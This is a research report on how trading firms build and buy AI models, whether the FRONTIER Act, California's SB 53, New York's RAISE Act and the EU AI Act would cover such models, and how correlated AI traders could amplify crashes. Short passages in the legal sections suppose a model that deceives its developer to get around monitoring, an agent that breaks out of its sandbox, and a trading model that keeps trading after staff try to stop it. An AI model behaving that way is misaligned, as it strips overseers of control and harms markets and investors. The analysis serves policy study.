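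Khoury's job at Hudson River Trading is largely to manage this trade-off. Researchers there look for the Pareto frontier, the set of models that they can make more accurate only by making them slower, and faster only by making them less accurate. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* quotes Khoury's summary of the difficulty: "LLMs are good at predicting one minute out", but not fast enough to make money from it. (LLM stands for large language model, which Blockworks uses loosely for price models too.)

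Blockworks takes this to mean that a useful one-minute prediction needs about a minute of computing. That seems wrong, because Blockworks also estimates that an advanced language model might take a million times longer than 100 nanoseconds, which is a tenth of a second. A better explanation is that faster rivals trade first. If a share is about to rise three cents over the next minute, and faster firms push it up two cents within 50 milliseconds, a slower model can correctly predict the remaining cent and still not cover the cost of the trade.

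Many price models are small because they have to run fast. Minsky says that a lab concentrates on one general model, whereas Jane Street trains many specialised ones for particular streams of data. It also retrains them continually, because they become less accurate as markets change. A cluster of 30,000 GPUs may therefore be running thousands of experiments on small models. But firms that trade more slowly can use larger models, and Bloomberg's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025) reports that Hudson River Trading increasingly holds positions for days or even weeks.

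Trading firms already rely heavily on these models. Hudson River Trading's job advert *AI Researcher* (2025) says they drive "a significant fraction" of the firm's trading. The Odd Lots summary says AI drives all of it, but the advert is more reliable because the firm wrote it. However, no neural network at Hudson River Trading sends orders directly to an exchange. The model produces a plan, and conventional software with built-in risk checks determines what to execute.

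Firms could avoid much of this expense if a ready-made model worked as well. AI Street's *Beyond Text* describes a study in which general forecasting models did worse on stock data than much simpler techniques. Fine-tuning helped a little, but the same designs did far better when the researchers trained them from scratch on financial data alone, as Jane Street and Hudson River Trading do.

### Bridgewater's adapted language model

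A firm has less reason to train a model from scratch when its data is text. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge fund companies, wanted a model to pick out what its investors should read. Its AI team reported the results in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in June 2026. Bridgewater used the company's fine-tuning service, Tinker.

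The team chose six tasks. Three involved judging relevance, for example whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and three involved separating original analysis from boilerplate in documents and emails. Bridgewater's investors supplied the correct answers and wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in daily work.

Good training data was hard to get. The team first bought labels from people who were not investors, and many of the labels were wrong. It then trained a model on those labels and sent its expensive experts only the examples where the model's answer differed from the label, because those examples were either difficult or mislabelled.

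Bridgewater started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training software rewards correct answers. Standard reinforcement learning fell short, so the team made several changes. It alternated between tasks instead of mixing them, which was especially important because the final model's accuracy fell to 72.2% without this change. The team also penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and updated that earlier version only when accuracy on separate data reached a new high.

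| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT with simple instructions | About 50% |
| The best of the labs' models with expert-written instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before fine-tuning | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after Bridgewater's full method | 84.7% |

The best lab model was OpenAI's GPT 5.5, according to Hedge Fund Alpha. Bridgewater's model made 29.8% fewer mistakes, with an error rate of 15.3% compared with 21.8%, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run.

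The comparison reflects less badly on the labs than it seems to, because Bridgewater picked the tasks, defined the right answers and fine-tuned only its own model. Labs have also released newer models since. The comparison is still good evidence that a financial firm can fine-tune a free model to beat the best commercial one at a narrow job it cares about.

Bridgewater fine-tuned Qwen3-235B through a rented service, without managing any GPUs, so a regulator who looked only for companies with large data centres would miss it. However, the fine-tuning taught the model to sort documents, and nothing in the results suggests that it made the model more capable in general. Any dangerous abilities the model has were probably already in the original, which anybody can download.

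Jump Trading's *Domain-Adapted Agents for Quantitative Research at Scale*, a conference abstract, describes fine-tuning language models on text "to produce live trading signals". An error in these models could affect a trade, whereas one in Bridgewater's filter might waste a few minutes of an investor's reading time.

### General models that firms buy

Man Group, a large British asset manager, relies mainly on general models, both commercial and open-weight. Its technology chief, Gary Collier, and its head of data and AI, Tushara Fernando, described this on a podcast in July 2026. By then, the firm's token use had grown 86-fold since January. The Transcript Desk published a transcript titled *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*.

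Man Group has built a system of AI agents that does most of the work of a quantitative researcher. Some agents read academic papers and datasets and propose trading ideas. Others write the code and test the ideas on past market data, and others evaluate the results. A human committee makes the final decision. By July, it had approved 15 or 20 models from this process to trade clients' money.

Fernando recommends the latest frontier models for writing code, but thinks the firm's own data matters most for research into new strategies and that a frontier model alone "will get you nowhere" there. The firm has looked at fine-tuning but gets more benefit from labelling its data clearly.

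The distinction between buying a model and training one is less clear at Man Group and Hudson River Trading. Man Group can get new trading models that no lab has seen without training a language model, because the language models it buys write them. Hudson River Trading trains its own price models and also buys general AI. Its staff use so much of it that part of another Odd Lots episode, *Inside Hudson River Trading's Blistering Token Burn*, is about what they spend on tokens.

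### How a hedge fund produced DeepSeek

The clearest case of a financial firm producing a general model is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer used neural networks to trade and bought thousands of Nvidia GPUs to do so. In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company, with High-Flyer's backing, to pursue general AI. DeepSeek trained language models and released their weights, and in January 2025 its R1 model made it famous by performing close to the best American models of the time.

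DeepSeek inherited money, chips and engineers who knew how to train large networks from High-Flyer. It used them to train new models on text and code, rather than turning High-Flyer's trading models into a chatbot. Jane Street and Hudson River Trading have more of all three resources than High-Flyer had in 2023. Jane Street also recruits people with experience of pre-training language models, according to songkwwwwwww, although the same skills are useful for price models.

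So a trading firm could probably build a capable general model within a couple of years if it wanted to. But DeepSeek is a poor example of a hidden model, because Liang put the work in a separate company and gave the results away. DeepSeek is now an AI lab that any law on AI labs could cover. To support the objection to embedded evaluators, a firm would have to build such a model and keep it to itself, and no public evidence identifies one that has.

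People in the industry disagree about whether more funds will try to build their own language models. Richard Craib, founder of the hedge fund Numerai, told Hedgeweek that a fund that can't build its own is "severely hamstrung". Hedgeweek writes that Numerai "runs its own LLMs", but this may just mean that it runs open-weight models rather than training its own. Joe O'Donnell, whose company sells AI tools to investors, doubts that many funds can build a model good enough to make a material difference. Both Craib and O'Donnell have products to promote. George Kailias, who runs another AI-based fund, says the cost makes sense only for the largest firms.

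### Is trading "AGI complete"?

Minsky has offered a reason to expect trading firms to end up with general models anyway, arguing that trading is "AGI complete". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The phrase is adapted from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also solve all the others. As Blockworks reports the argument, trading means working out what things are worth, and every other problem in the world can affect the answer. For example, the price of wheat next year may depend on the weather, a war and a change in the law.

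A firm can make billions without understanding all of those things, as a perfect trader would have to. It can do so by being right 50.1% of the time about price moves over the next few minutes, using a model that has never processed a word about wheat. Minsky's argument establishes at most that better general intelligence would always be of some use to a trader, as it would be to people in many other jobs.

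Minsky's other remarks count against a stronger reading of the claim. He says that Jane Street prefers specialised models, and that human traders still do better than models on the most volatile days, which are often the most profitable. The claim is also useful for recruiting researchers who would otherwise join a frontier lab, and Jane Street's recruitment page has a welcome message for people who heard the interview.

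Models that can read and reason are more useful for trading over longer periods. Orders already in the market largely determine the price over one minute, but news, politics and each company's prospects matter more over several weeks. If Hudson River Trading continues to hold positions for longer, it will have more use for general AI. It could still buy that from a lab, as Man Group does, for far less than it would cost to train a frontier model.

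### Why the figures on AI-driven funds look so small

*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, summarises a study of 7,896 American hedge funds by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David X. Xu. AI-driven funds held only about 1.2% to 1.4% of US hedge fund assets from 2022 to 2024. Their assets were about $12 billion in 2024.

The study covers much less than all use of AI in trading, because it counts a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentions AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trading signals. A fund would not qualify just for using a model like Bridgewater's to sort documents, and a secretive fund that described its methods vaguely would not qualify either. The data also end in 2024, before Man Group's agents had produced any of the models described above.

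More importantly, the study leaves out proprietary trading firms such as Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and XTX, which have the largest known private clusters. Assets are also a poor measure of these firms' activity, because the firms may buy and sell the same shares many times a day. Jane Street says it trades $400 billion a day. That figure gives some idea of how much activity is missing from the figure of $12 billion in assets, although the two are not comparable.

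### What outsiders cannot find out

None of the firms in the table has published the number of weights in its largest model or the compute used to train it. The firms also haven't disclosed how they divide their GPUs among training new models, running finished ones and testing strategies on past data. A cloud provider knows how many chips a trading firm rents, but it may not know what the firm does with them. It is also unclear which firms let language-model agents write and run code on live systems. That access would matter more for safety than the size of any price model.

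A firm's computing power sets only an upper limit on the size of the models it trains. At 10^15 operations a second each, 25,000 GPUs training a single model would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 46 days. XTX would have to stop all its other research for that long, and its older chips would probably take longer. With 100,000 GPUs, the run would take about 12 days, which a firm could fit between other projects. Minsky's description of many small, specialised models suggests that Jane Street has little reason to try, but it comes from the firm itself, and no outsider has published a check of it.

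## Would current laws and bills cover a model trained inside a trading firm?

Frontier AI laws would probably not cover a model that only predicts prices, however much computing power a trading firm used to train it. American laws and bills with a compute threshold would cover a general language model that the firm trained from scratch above that threshold, even if nobody outside the firm used it. They would rarely cover a firm that fine-tuned another developer's open-weight model.

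California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three, finds that they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on safety frameworks. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but one of its bills, the FRONTIER Act, is detailed, and its main definitions closely match California's. Most of an analysis of how that bill would affect a trading firm would therefore also apply to California's law.

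### How the FRONTIER Act defines the models it covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised to release the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

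Four definitions in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), largely determine whether a trading firm would have any duties.

- **Foundation model.** An AI model that somebody offers or uses in interstate or foreign commerce and that meets three conditions. Its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it "for generality of output", and people can adapt it to a wide range of distinct tasks.
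- **Frontier model.** A foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies.
- **Deploy.** To make a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving an outsider access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.
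- **Catastrophic risk.** A foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident.

The definition of catastrophic risk also requires the model to have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. "Property" includes intangible property but excludes "the loss of value of equity", so a fall in share prices does not count towards the billion-dollar threshold.

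Because the definition of a foundation model includes the words "or uses", a firm can't avoid it merely by keeping its model private. Doing so affects only the duties that depend on deployment.

The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could by regulation raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The July text does not let the official lower them. If better methods let a trading firm build an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

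### What developers of different sizes would owe

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model. Further duties depend on the company's size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates.

| Tier | Size test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
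| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; register and disclose major owners |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

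Each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Fines for breaking most of these duties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

An event can be a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts, and so does loss of control of the model. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

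The verification organisation is the closest thing in the bill to an embedded evaluator. The developer must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work must cover risks from internal use as well as from release. But the bill doesn't require the organisation to base anyone permanently in the developer's office, and it limits these assessments to the largest companies.

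If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. This emergency power would apply to frontier developers of every size.

### A price model, test by test

Suppose a proprietary trading firm has 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% use, the firm's chips would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A firm with 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. Several trading firms have disclosed or planned clusters of roughly these sizes, so they could reach the compute threshold.

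A price model that used all of this compute would be an odd thing to build. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each piece of data. A model trained once on 5 trillion market events would therefore need about 3.3 trillion weights to reach the threshold, which would make it far too slow for most trades. The firm could train a smaller model on the same data several times, but the model would probably learn less from each pass.

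Trading firms more often train many specialised models. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a firm could train a thousand price models with 10^23 operations each, or 10^26 in total, without any of them coming close to it.

Even if the firm trains the giant model, it must also be a foundation model to be covered. Several decades of records from share, futures and cryptocurrency markets might well count as a broad data set. It is debatable whether people can adapt the model to a wide range of distinct tasks. It could perhaps estimate fair values, forecast volatility and help time large orders, but these are all financial tasks. The model will probably fail the condition that it be designed for general output, because the firm designed it to predict markets.

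A regulator could still argue that a statute covers such networks, since Khoury of Hudson River Trading calls them foundation models. But a model has to meet all three conditions, and a researcher's use of the term doesn't determine its legal meaning. The argument would be stronger for a model that also read news, answered questions and wrote trading code.

Jane Street's revenue in 2025 alone was several times the $5 billion needed for the bill's highest size tier. The bill also has a $10 billion test for AI spending, which counts money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any AI, not only frontier models. Jane Street's reported contract with Crusoe would cost about $7.8 billion over three years, and it has committed a further $6 billion to CoreWeave. If most of that money goes to training models, the firm could eventually pass the spending test as well.

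Some of the money might not count. The bill covers only amounts that a company has paid or incurred, so a long contract wouldn't count all at once. The cost of running a finished model to trade is also arguably not development spending. But even if Jane Street met both size tests, the bill would impose no duties on it for its price models, because the tests apply only to frontier developers, and a company needs a frontier model to be a frontier developer.

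Suppose the giant price model misreads a burst of orders and sells heavily. Other firms' programs sell too, shares fall 8%, and investors lose two trillion dollars on paper. None of this counts as property damage under the bill because it is all lost equity value.

The July text of the bill doesn't settle whether losses on bonds or currency contracts count as loss of property. It excludes only equity, which might suggest that a fall in the price of other assets can count. A lawyer for the firm could reply that a bondholder whose bond has fallen in price still owns the bond and so has lost no property.

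The crash would probably fail the conduct test in any case. A model that sells because it expects prices to fall has not attacked a computer, stolen anything or evaded control. It has done what its designers intended, though the results were terrible. A model would come closer to meeting the test if it learned, without any human oversight, to mislead other traders by placing orders it intended to cancel, since a prosecutor might describe the profits as theft by false pretences. It would also come closer if it found a way to keep trading after staff tried to stop it, which would look like evading its user's control.

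Even then, the definition applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover the price model. The exclusion of equity gets more attention than it deserves in this example, because the firm would still have no obligations if Congress removed the exclusion.

### A general language model that never leaves the firm

The result changes if the same firm spends its 116 days training a language model on text, code and market data. Suppose it continues training slightly past 10^26 operations, uses the model to run research agents, and never offers it to anyone else.

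This is a foundation model, because the firm trained it on broad data for general output and can adapt it to many tasks. It has also passed the compute threshold, so it is a frontier model and the firm is a frontier developer. The firm never deploys the model as the bill defines deployment, so it doesn't have to publish a report on it, but it does have to report critical safety incidents. If one of the firm's agents broke out of its sandbox and staff lost control of it, the firm would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

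The training run alone would not make the firm a large developer. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, it would cost about $174 million, well short of $1 billion. But because the firm is now a frontier developer, its spending on price models also counts. A start-up that trained the same model and spent nothing else on AI would stay in the lowest tier, while a big trading firm could fall into one of the two higher tiers.

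A large developer would have to publish its safety framework and, for each audit, a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It would also have to appear on a public list of large frontier developers and, if it was privately held, tell the government who owned 5% or more of it. The firm could redact trade secrets from published documents, but it couldn't hide that it had a frontier model. These disclosures would be a considerable change for a business that normally reveals as little as it can.

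The duties would also govern how the firm used the model. Its framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use the model internally, and its regular summaries to the government would cover the catastrophic risks of that use. In the highest tier, the verification organisation would examine the firm's controls from the inside. The bill's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention selling AI, so it would cover a private user that has trained its own frontier model, contrary to the objection that oversight stops at the frontier labs.

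The firm might avoid these duties by stopping training at 9 × 10^25 operations, with little loss in the model's ability. Later fine-tuning also counts toward the total, however. If the firm stopped at 4 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^24 a month to keep the model current, it would cross the threshold in the 31st month.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the firm's honesty. A lab can hardly hide a frontier model that it sells to the public, but a trading firm could fail to register, perhaps after persuading itself that its model was too specialised to count. The Commerce Department would accept confidential incident reports from the public, so an employee could report the firm. Without such a report, officials might not know there was anything to investigate.

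### A model adapted from somebody else's

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, and Bridgewater's experience with Qwen3-235B shows that it can be enough for a valuable financial task. That model uses about 22 billion of its weights for each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the threshold. Bridgewater's fine-tuning would have added very little to that.

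Newer open-weight models may be larger. Suppose a lab uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train one, and a trading firm downloads it and trains it further with 10^22 more. The modified model's total compute exceeds the threshold, though the firm contributed only about 1/20,000 of that compute.

Under California's law, the trading firm is clearly not a frontier developer. The definition, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces, covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the firm has not. The FRONTIER Act's wording is looser. It covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using the threshold amount of compute, but it doesn't say as plainly that the entity must have supplied the compute itself. A regulator could try to add the lab's compute to the firm's,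 but the more natural reading is that the lab trained the frontier model and the firm adjusted it.

An emergency order might still affect the firm. By default, an order against a frontier model would also apply to models made by changing its weights, including through fine-tuning. But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know about the order and act in concert with them. A trading firm that had downloaded the weights a year earlier and never spoken to the lab could argue that it was acting alone.

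### How the revenue test changed

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. Under the draft's simpler test, a developer was large if it had more than $500 million of gross revenue in the previous calendar year, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much AI a company is building. A new lab can raise billions of dollars and train enormous models before it has sold anything, and under the draft it would not have had the duties of a large developer. An established trading firm would have met the revenue test every year, however much or little it spent on AI. In both versions, however, a company's size matters only if it has a frontier model.

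The FRONTIER Act made two changes. It gave basic duties to every frontier developer, with no minimum revenue, and it added AI spending to the test for the higher tiers. Three invented companies, each with a frontier model, show the effect:

| Company | Large under the June draft? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm with $600 million of revenue a year and $200 million of AI spending over three years | Yes | No, because it spends too little on AI |
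| Start-up with $60 million of revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years | No | Yes |
| Start-up with no revenue and $3 billion of AI spending over three years | No | No, because it has no revenue |

The start-up with no revenue would still have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an annual audit. The new test therefore closes only part of the gap. It also favours trading firms that use AI modestly, while the biggest spenders would meet either version of the test.

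The two versions would also affect state laws differently. The June draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it could have displaced all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the ban would make it do more harm than good.

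The sponsors narrowed that ban in July, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws. A weaker federal law therefore can't exempt trading firms in New York from that state's rules.

### The other laws and bills

Most of the alternatives also use a model's size or generality as the first test of whether they cover it. They differ more in how they treat a model that its developer keeps for its own use.

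| Law or bill | What it covers | A model that only its developer uses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models and labs; the sponsors' announcement gives no compute or revenue figure | Government evaluators inside a covered company could examine its internal use | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, through a licensing system | Approval comes before release, so an unreleased model would apparently not need it | Senate bill, not passed |
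| California's SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations; extra duties for developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year | Covered: incident reports from all frontier developers, and regular summaries of internal risk from large ones | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | Covered if the developer builds or operates the model in New York | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
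| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Covered above 10^25 operations; a smaller model is exempt if the use is purely internal, inessential to any service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

#### California and New York

SB 53 would treat the trading firm's two models much as the FRONTIER Act would. It would cover the general language model but leave out the price model, because SB 53 defines a foundation model the same way. A large trading firm would meet California's $500 million revenue test without counting its AI spending. SB 53 also does not count loss of equity value as property damage.

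California's definitions may change more easily than the federal ones. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to keep the law covering frontier models and well-resourced developers. But it can only advise, and the stated aim is to keep up with the frontier, so it has little reason to recommend covering small, specialised models.

The RAISE Act matters more in practice to trading firms because Jane Street and Hudson River Trading are headquartered in New York. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined covered developers partly by their spending on training. The amendments replaced that test with California's combination of compute and revenue. They also placed the office that will oversee large frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will therefore work alongside people who understand finance,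 but the law gives it no authority over a price model that isn't a frontier model.

#### The European Union

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI start at a much lower level of compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model may be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, a model is presumed under the Act to carry systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The imaginary firm's 25,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in less than 12 days.

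Besides using enough compute, a model must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks to be covered. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a weather model that falls outside the rules despite using 10^24 operations. A price model is very similar, since it also predicts the next measurements from a long record of past ones.

The firm's general language model would qualify as general-purpose, and keeping it in-house would not take it outside the rules. In principle, a company that uses its own model in its own systems can count as having placed it on the market. The Act's recitals, which guide how courts read the law but are not binding, include an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But the same recital adds that models with systemic risk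 should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the firm's model took ten times that many.

The exception could still help a firm whose general model stayed below 10^25 operations. A proprietary trading firm has a fairly good claim to it, because it has no clients. The claim is weaker if the firm is a market maker that uses the model to quote prices directly to customers. A hedge fund would have more difficulty, because investing clients' money is a service and a model that chooses the investments is essential to that service. If the fund's staff used the model only to summarise their meetings, the exception would probably apply. Under the American laws, it makes no difference whether the firm trades its own money or somebody else's.

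The EU's legal definition is also less likely than US ones to exclude a market crash. The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk, specific to the most capable general-purpose models, of a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The definition covers harm to society as a whole, sets no minimum number of deaths, and doesn't exclude equity losses. Systemic financial risk is a separate concept, but a crash caused by a general-purpose model could arguably be both.

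Fine-tuning would rarely bring a trading firm under these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. For Qwen3-235B, that would mean more than 1.5 × 10^24 operations, an enormous amount for fine-tuning a model to sort documents. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, which apply regardless of a system's size.

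#### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency "from frontier labs", with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

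The bill's sponsors give different reasons for it, which imply different coverage. Maloy wants companies to show that they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", but a trading firm's private model would not be widely used. Jacobs is worried about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, which a trading firm's model could do even if the firm never intended to release it.

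*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford see this as turning the Trump administration's current approach into law. The approval requirement is a powerful check on a lab with customers waiting, but it probably wouldn't cover a trading firm that never releases its model, unless the bill also treats internal use as release.

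Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would all let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who reintroduce their bills could then state whether they cover a trading firm's own model.

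## What harm could financial firms' AI do?

Financial firms' AI could plausibly cause very large losses and make a market crash worse. The evidence from real markets is mostly about older, simpler trading programs, while evidence about modern AI comes mainly from simulations and tests. The most frightening possibility, an agent that escapes its owner's control while holding money, has the least evidence. Most of these harms don't require a frontier model, so a firm could cause them with a model that frontier AI laws don't cover.

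### Firms that buy and sell together

A market is more stable when traders disagree, because somebody is willing to buy what others want to sell. If many firms' models respond to the same information in the same way, the firms build up the same holdings and later try to sell them at the same time. This could happen if the firms all use one language model, or if they train separate price models on the same exchange records.

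Borrowing makes the problem worse. Suppose three hedge funds use the same model, which has led each to buy 10 million of one company's shares at $100. Fund A borrowed $77.60 of the price of each share, fund B $76 and fund C $73.60. Their lenders require each loan to stay below 80% of the shares' value, and make any fund that reaches the limit sell half its shares. A reaches the limit when the price falls to $97, B at $95 and C at $92. Suppose also that every million shares sold lowers the price by 50 cents.

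| Event | Shares sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news about the company | None | $97.00 |
| A reaches its limit | 5 million | $94.50 |
| B reaches its limit | 5 million | $92.00 |
| C reaches its limit | 5 million | $89.50 |

The price has fallen $10.50 on news that justified a fall of $3. C loses about $99 million instead of $30 million, even though it borrowed the least. If B and C had used other models and bought other shares, the price would have stopped at $94.50.

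The spiral also stops if another investor buys. If a pension fund bought 2 million of A's shares, the price would fall only to $95.50 and B would not have to sell. Such a purchase is less likely when many firms use the same model, because many of the firms that would want the share already own it and are close to their own limits.

Something similar happened in August 2007, long before language models. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo argued that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, causing heavy losses over three days at other funds with similar computer-chosen portfolios. Prices then largely recovered. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas, describes a milder case from the summer of 2025. Funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4% in under two months while the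 broad market rose 8%. Sury blames crowded positions for the losses. Neither case shows that AI made the funds' portfolios alike.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) put eight traders running on GPT-4o into a simulated market for one share. The share paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5%, so the share was worth 1.40/0.05, or $28. When trading started at $14, the price rose towards $28. When it started at $56, the price stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds. The traders also followed their written instructions even when this lost them money.

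Lopez-Lira warns that AI traders built on similar models could respond to the same signal together. In *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*, *Risk.net* quotes him describing "very strange, correlated trading behaviour". But his paper doesn't measure how strong the correlation is. It also shows that one model can act as a value investor or a market maker depending on its instructions, so two funds that use the same model won't necessarily make the same trades.

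In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference, so buying from different labs may not make funds' trading much more diverse.

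Correlation matters because independent errors cancel out in a large group and shared ones don't. If each trader's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two traders' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error of N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues' figures imply that the correlation ρ is about one half. If a hundred traders made independent errors, the average of those errors would typically be one-tenth the size of a single trader's error. With a correlation of one half, it would be about 71%, and adding thousands more traders would barely reduce it.

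Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which they replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The more traders they replaced, the closer the price stayed to the share's true value. The researchers then showed every trader eight comments a round claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times its level in a market with only random traders.

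This probably overstates the danger, because the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower figure, and real news sources rarely all agree. The evidence for a link between capability and correlation is also weak, since it comes from only seven models, all far behind today's best.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper. Hansen and Lee used four language models to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had each received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what others had traded. The models based their decisions on their own hints 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hints because of others' trades in at most 9% of decisions, while the professionals did so in about 20%.

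That is reassuring about imitation, but firms can make similar trades without imitating one another. If ten funds' models read the same news feed, they all receive the same signal, and the more closely they follow it, the more alike their trades will be. Hansen and Lee also found that the models shared a weakness, making very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad. Another experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), also found accuracy together with similarity. Its language models kept prices near fair value, but their final portfolios were more alike than those of human traders.

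A Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished in May 2026 describes a trial with real money in which eight leading AI systems each received $10,000 per contest to trade American technology shares. Overall, they lost about a third of the money, though they traded differently under the same instructions. Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones.

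*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a much larger group, including 3,505 accounts that traded users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. The software around the model influenced the agents more than the strategies their users had written. For example, ranking an item just inside the top three of a displayed leaderboard, rather than just outside it, made agents about 1.75 times as likely to choose it. A popular trading app could therefore push thousands of agents into the same asset even if their users gave different instructions.

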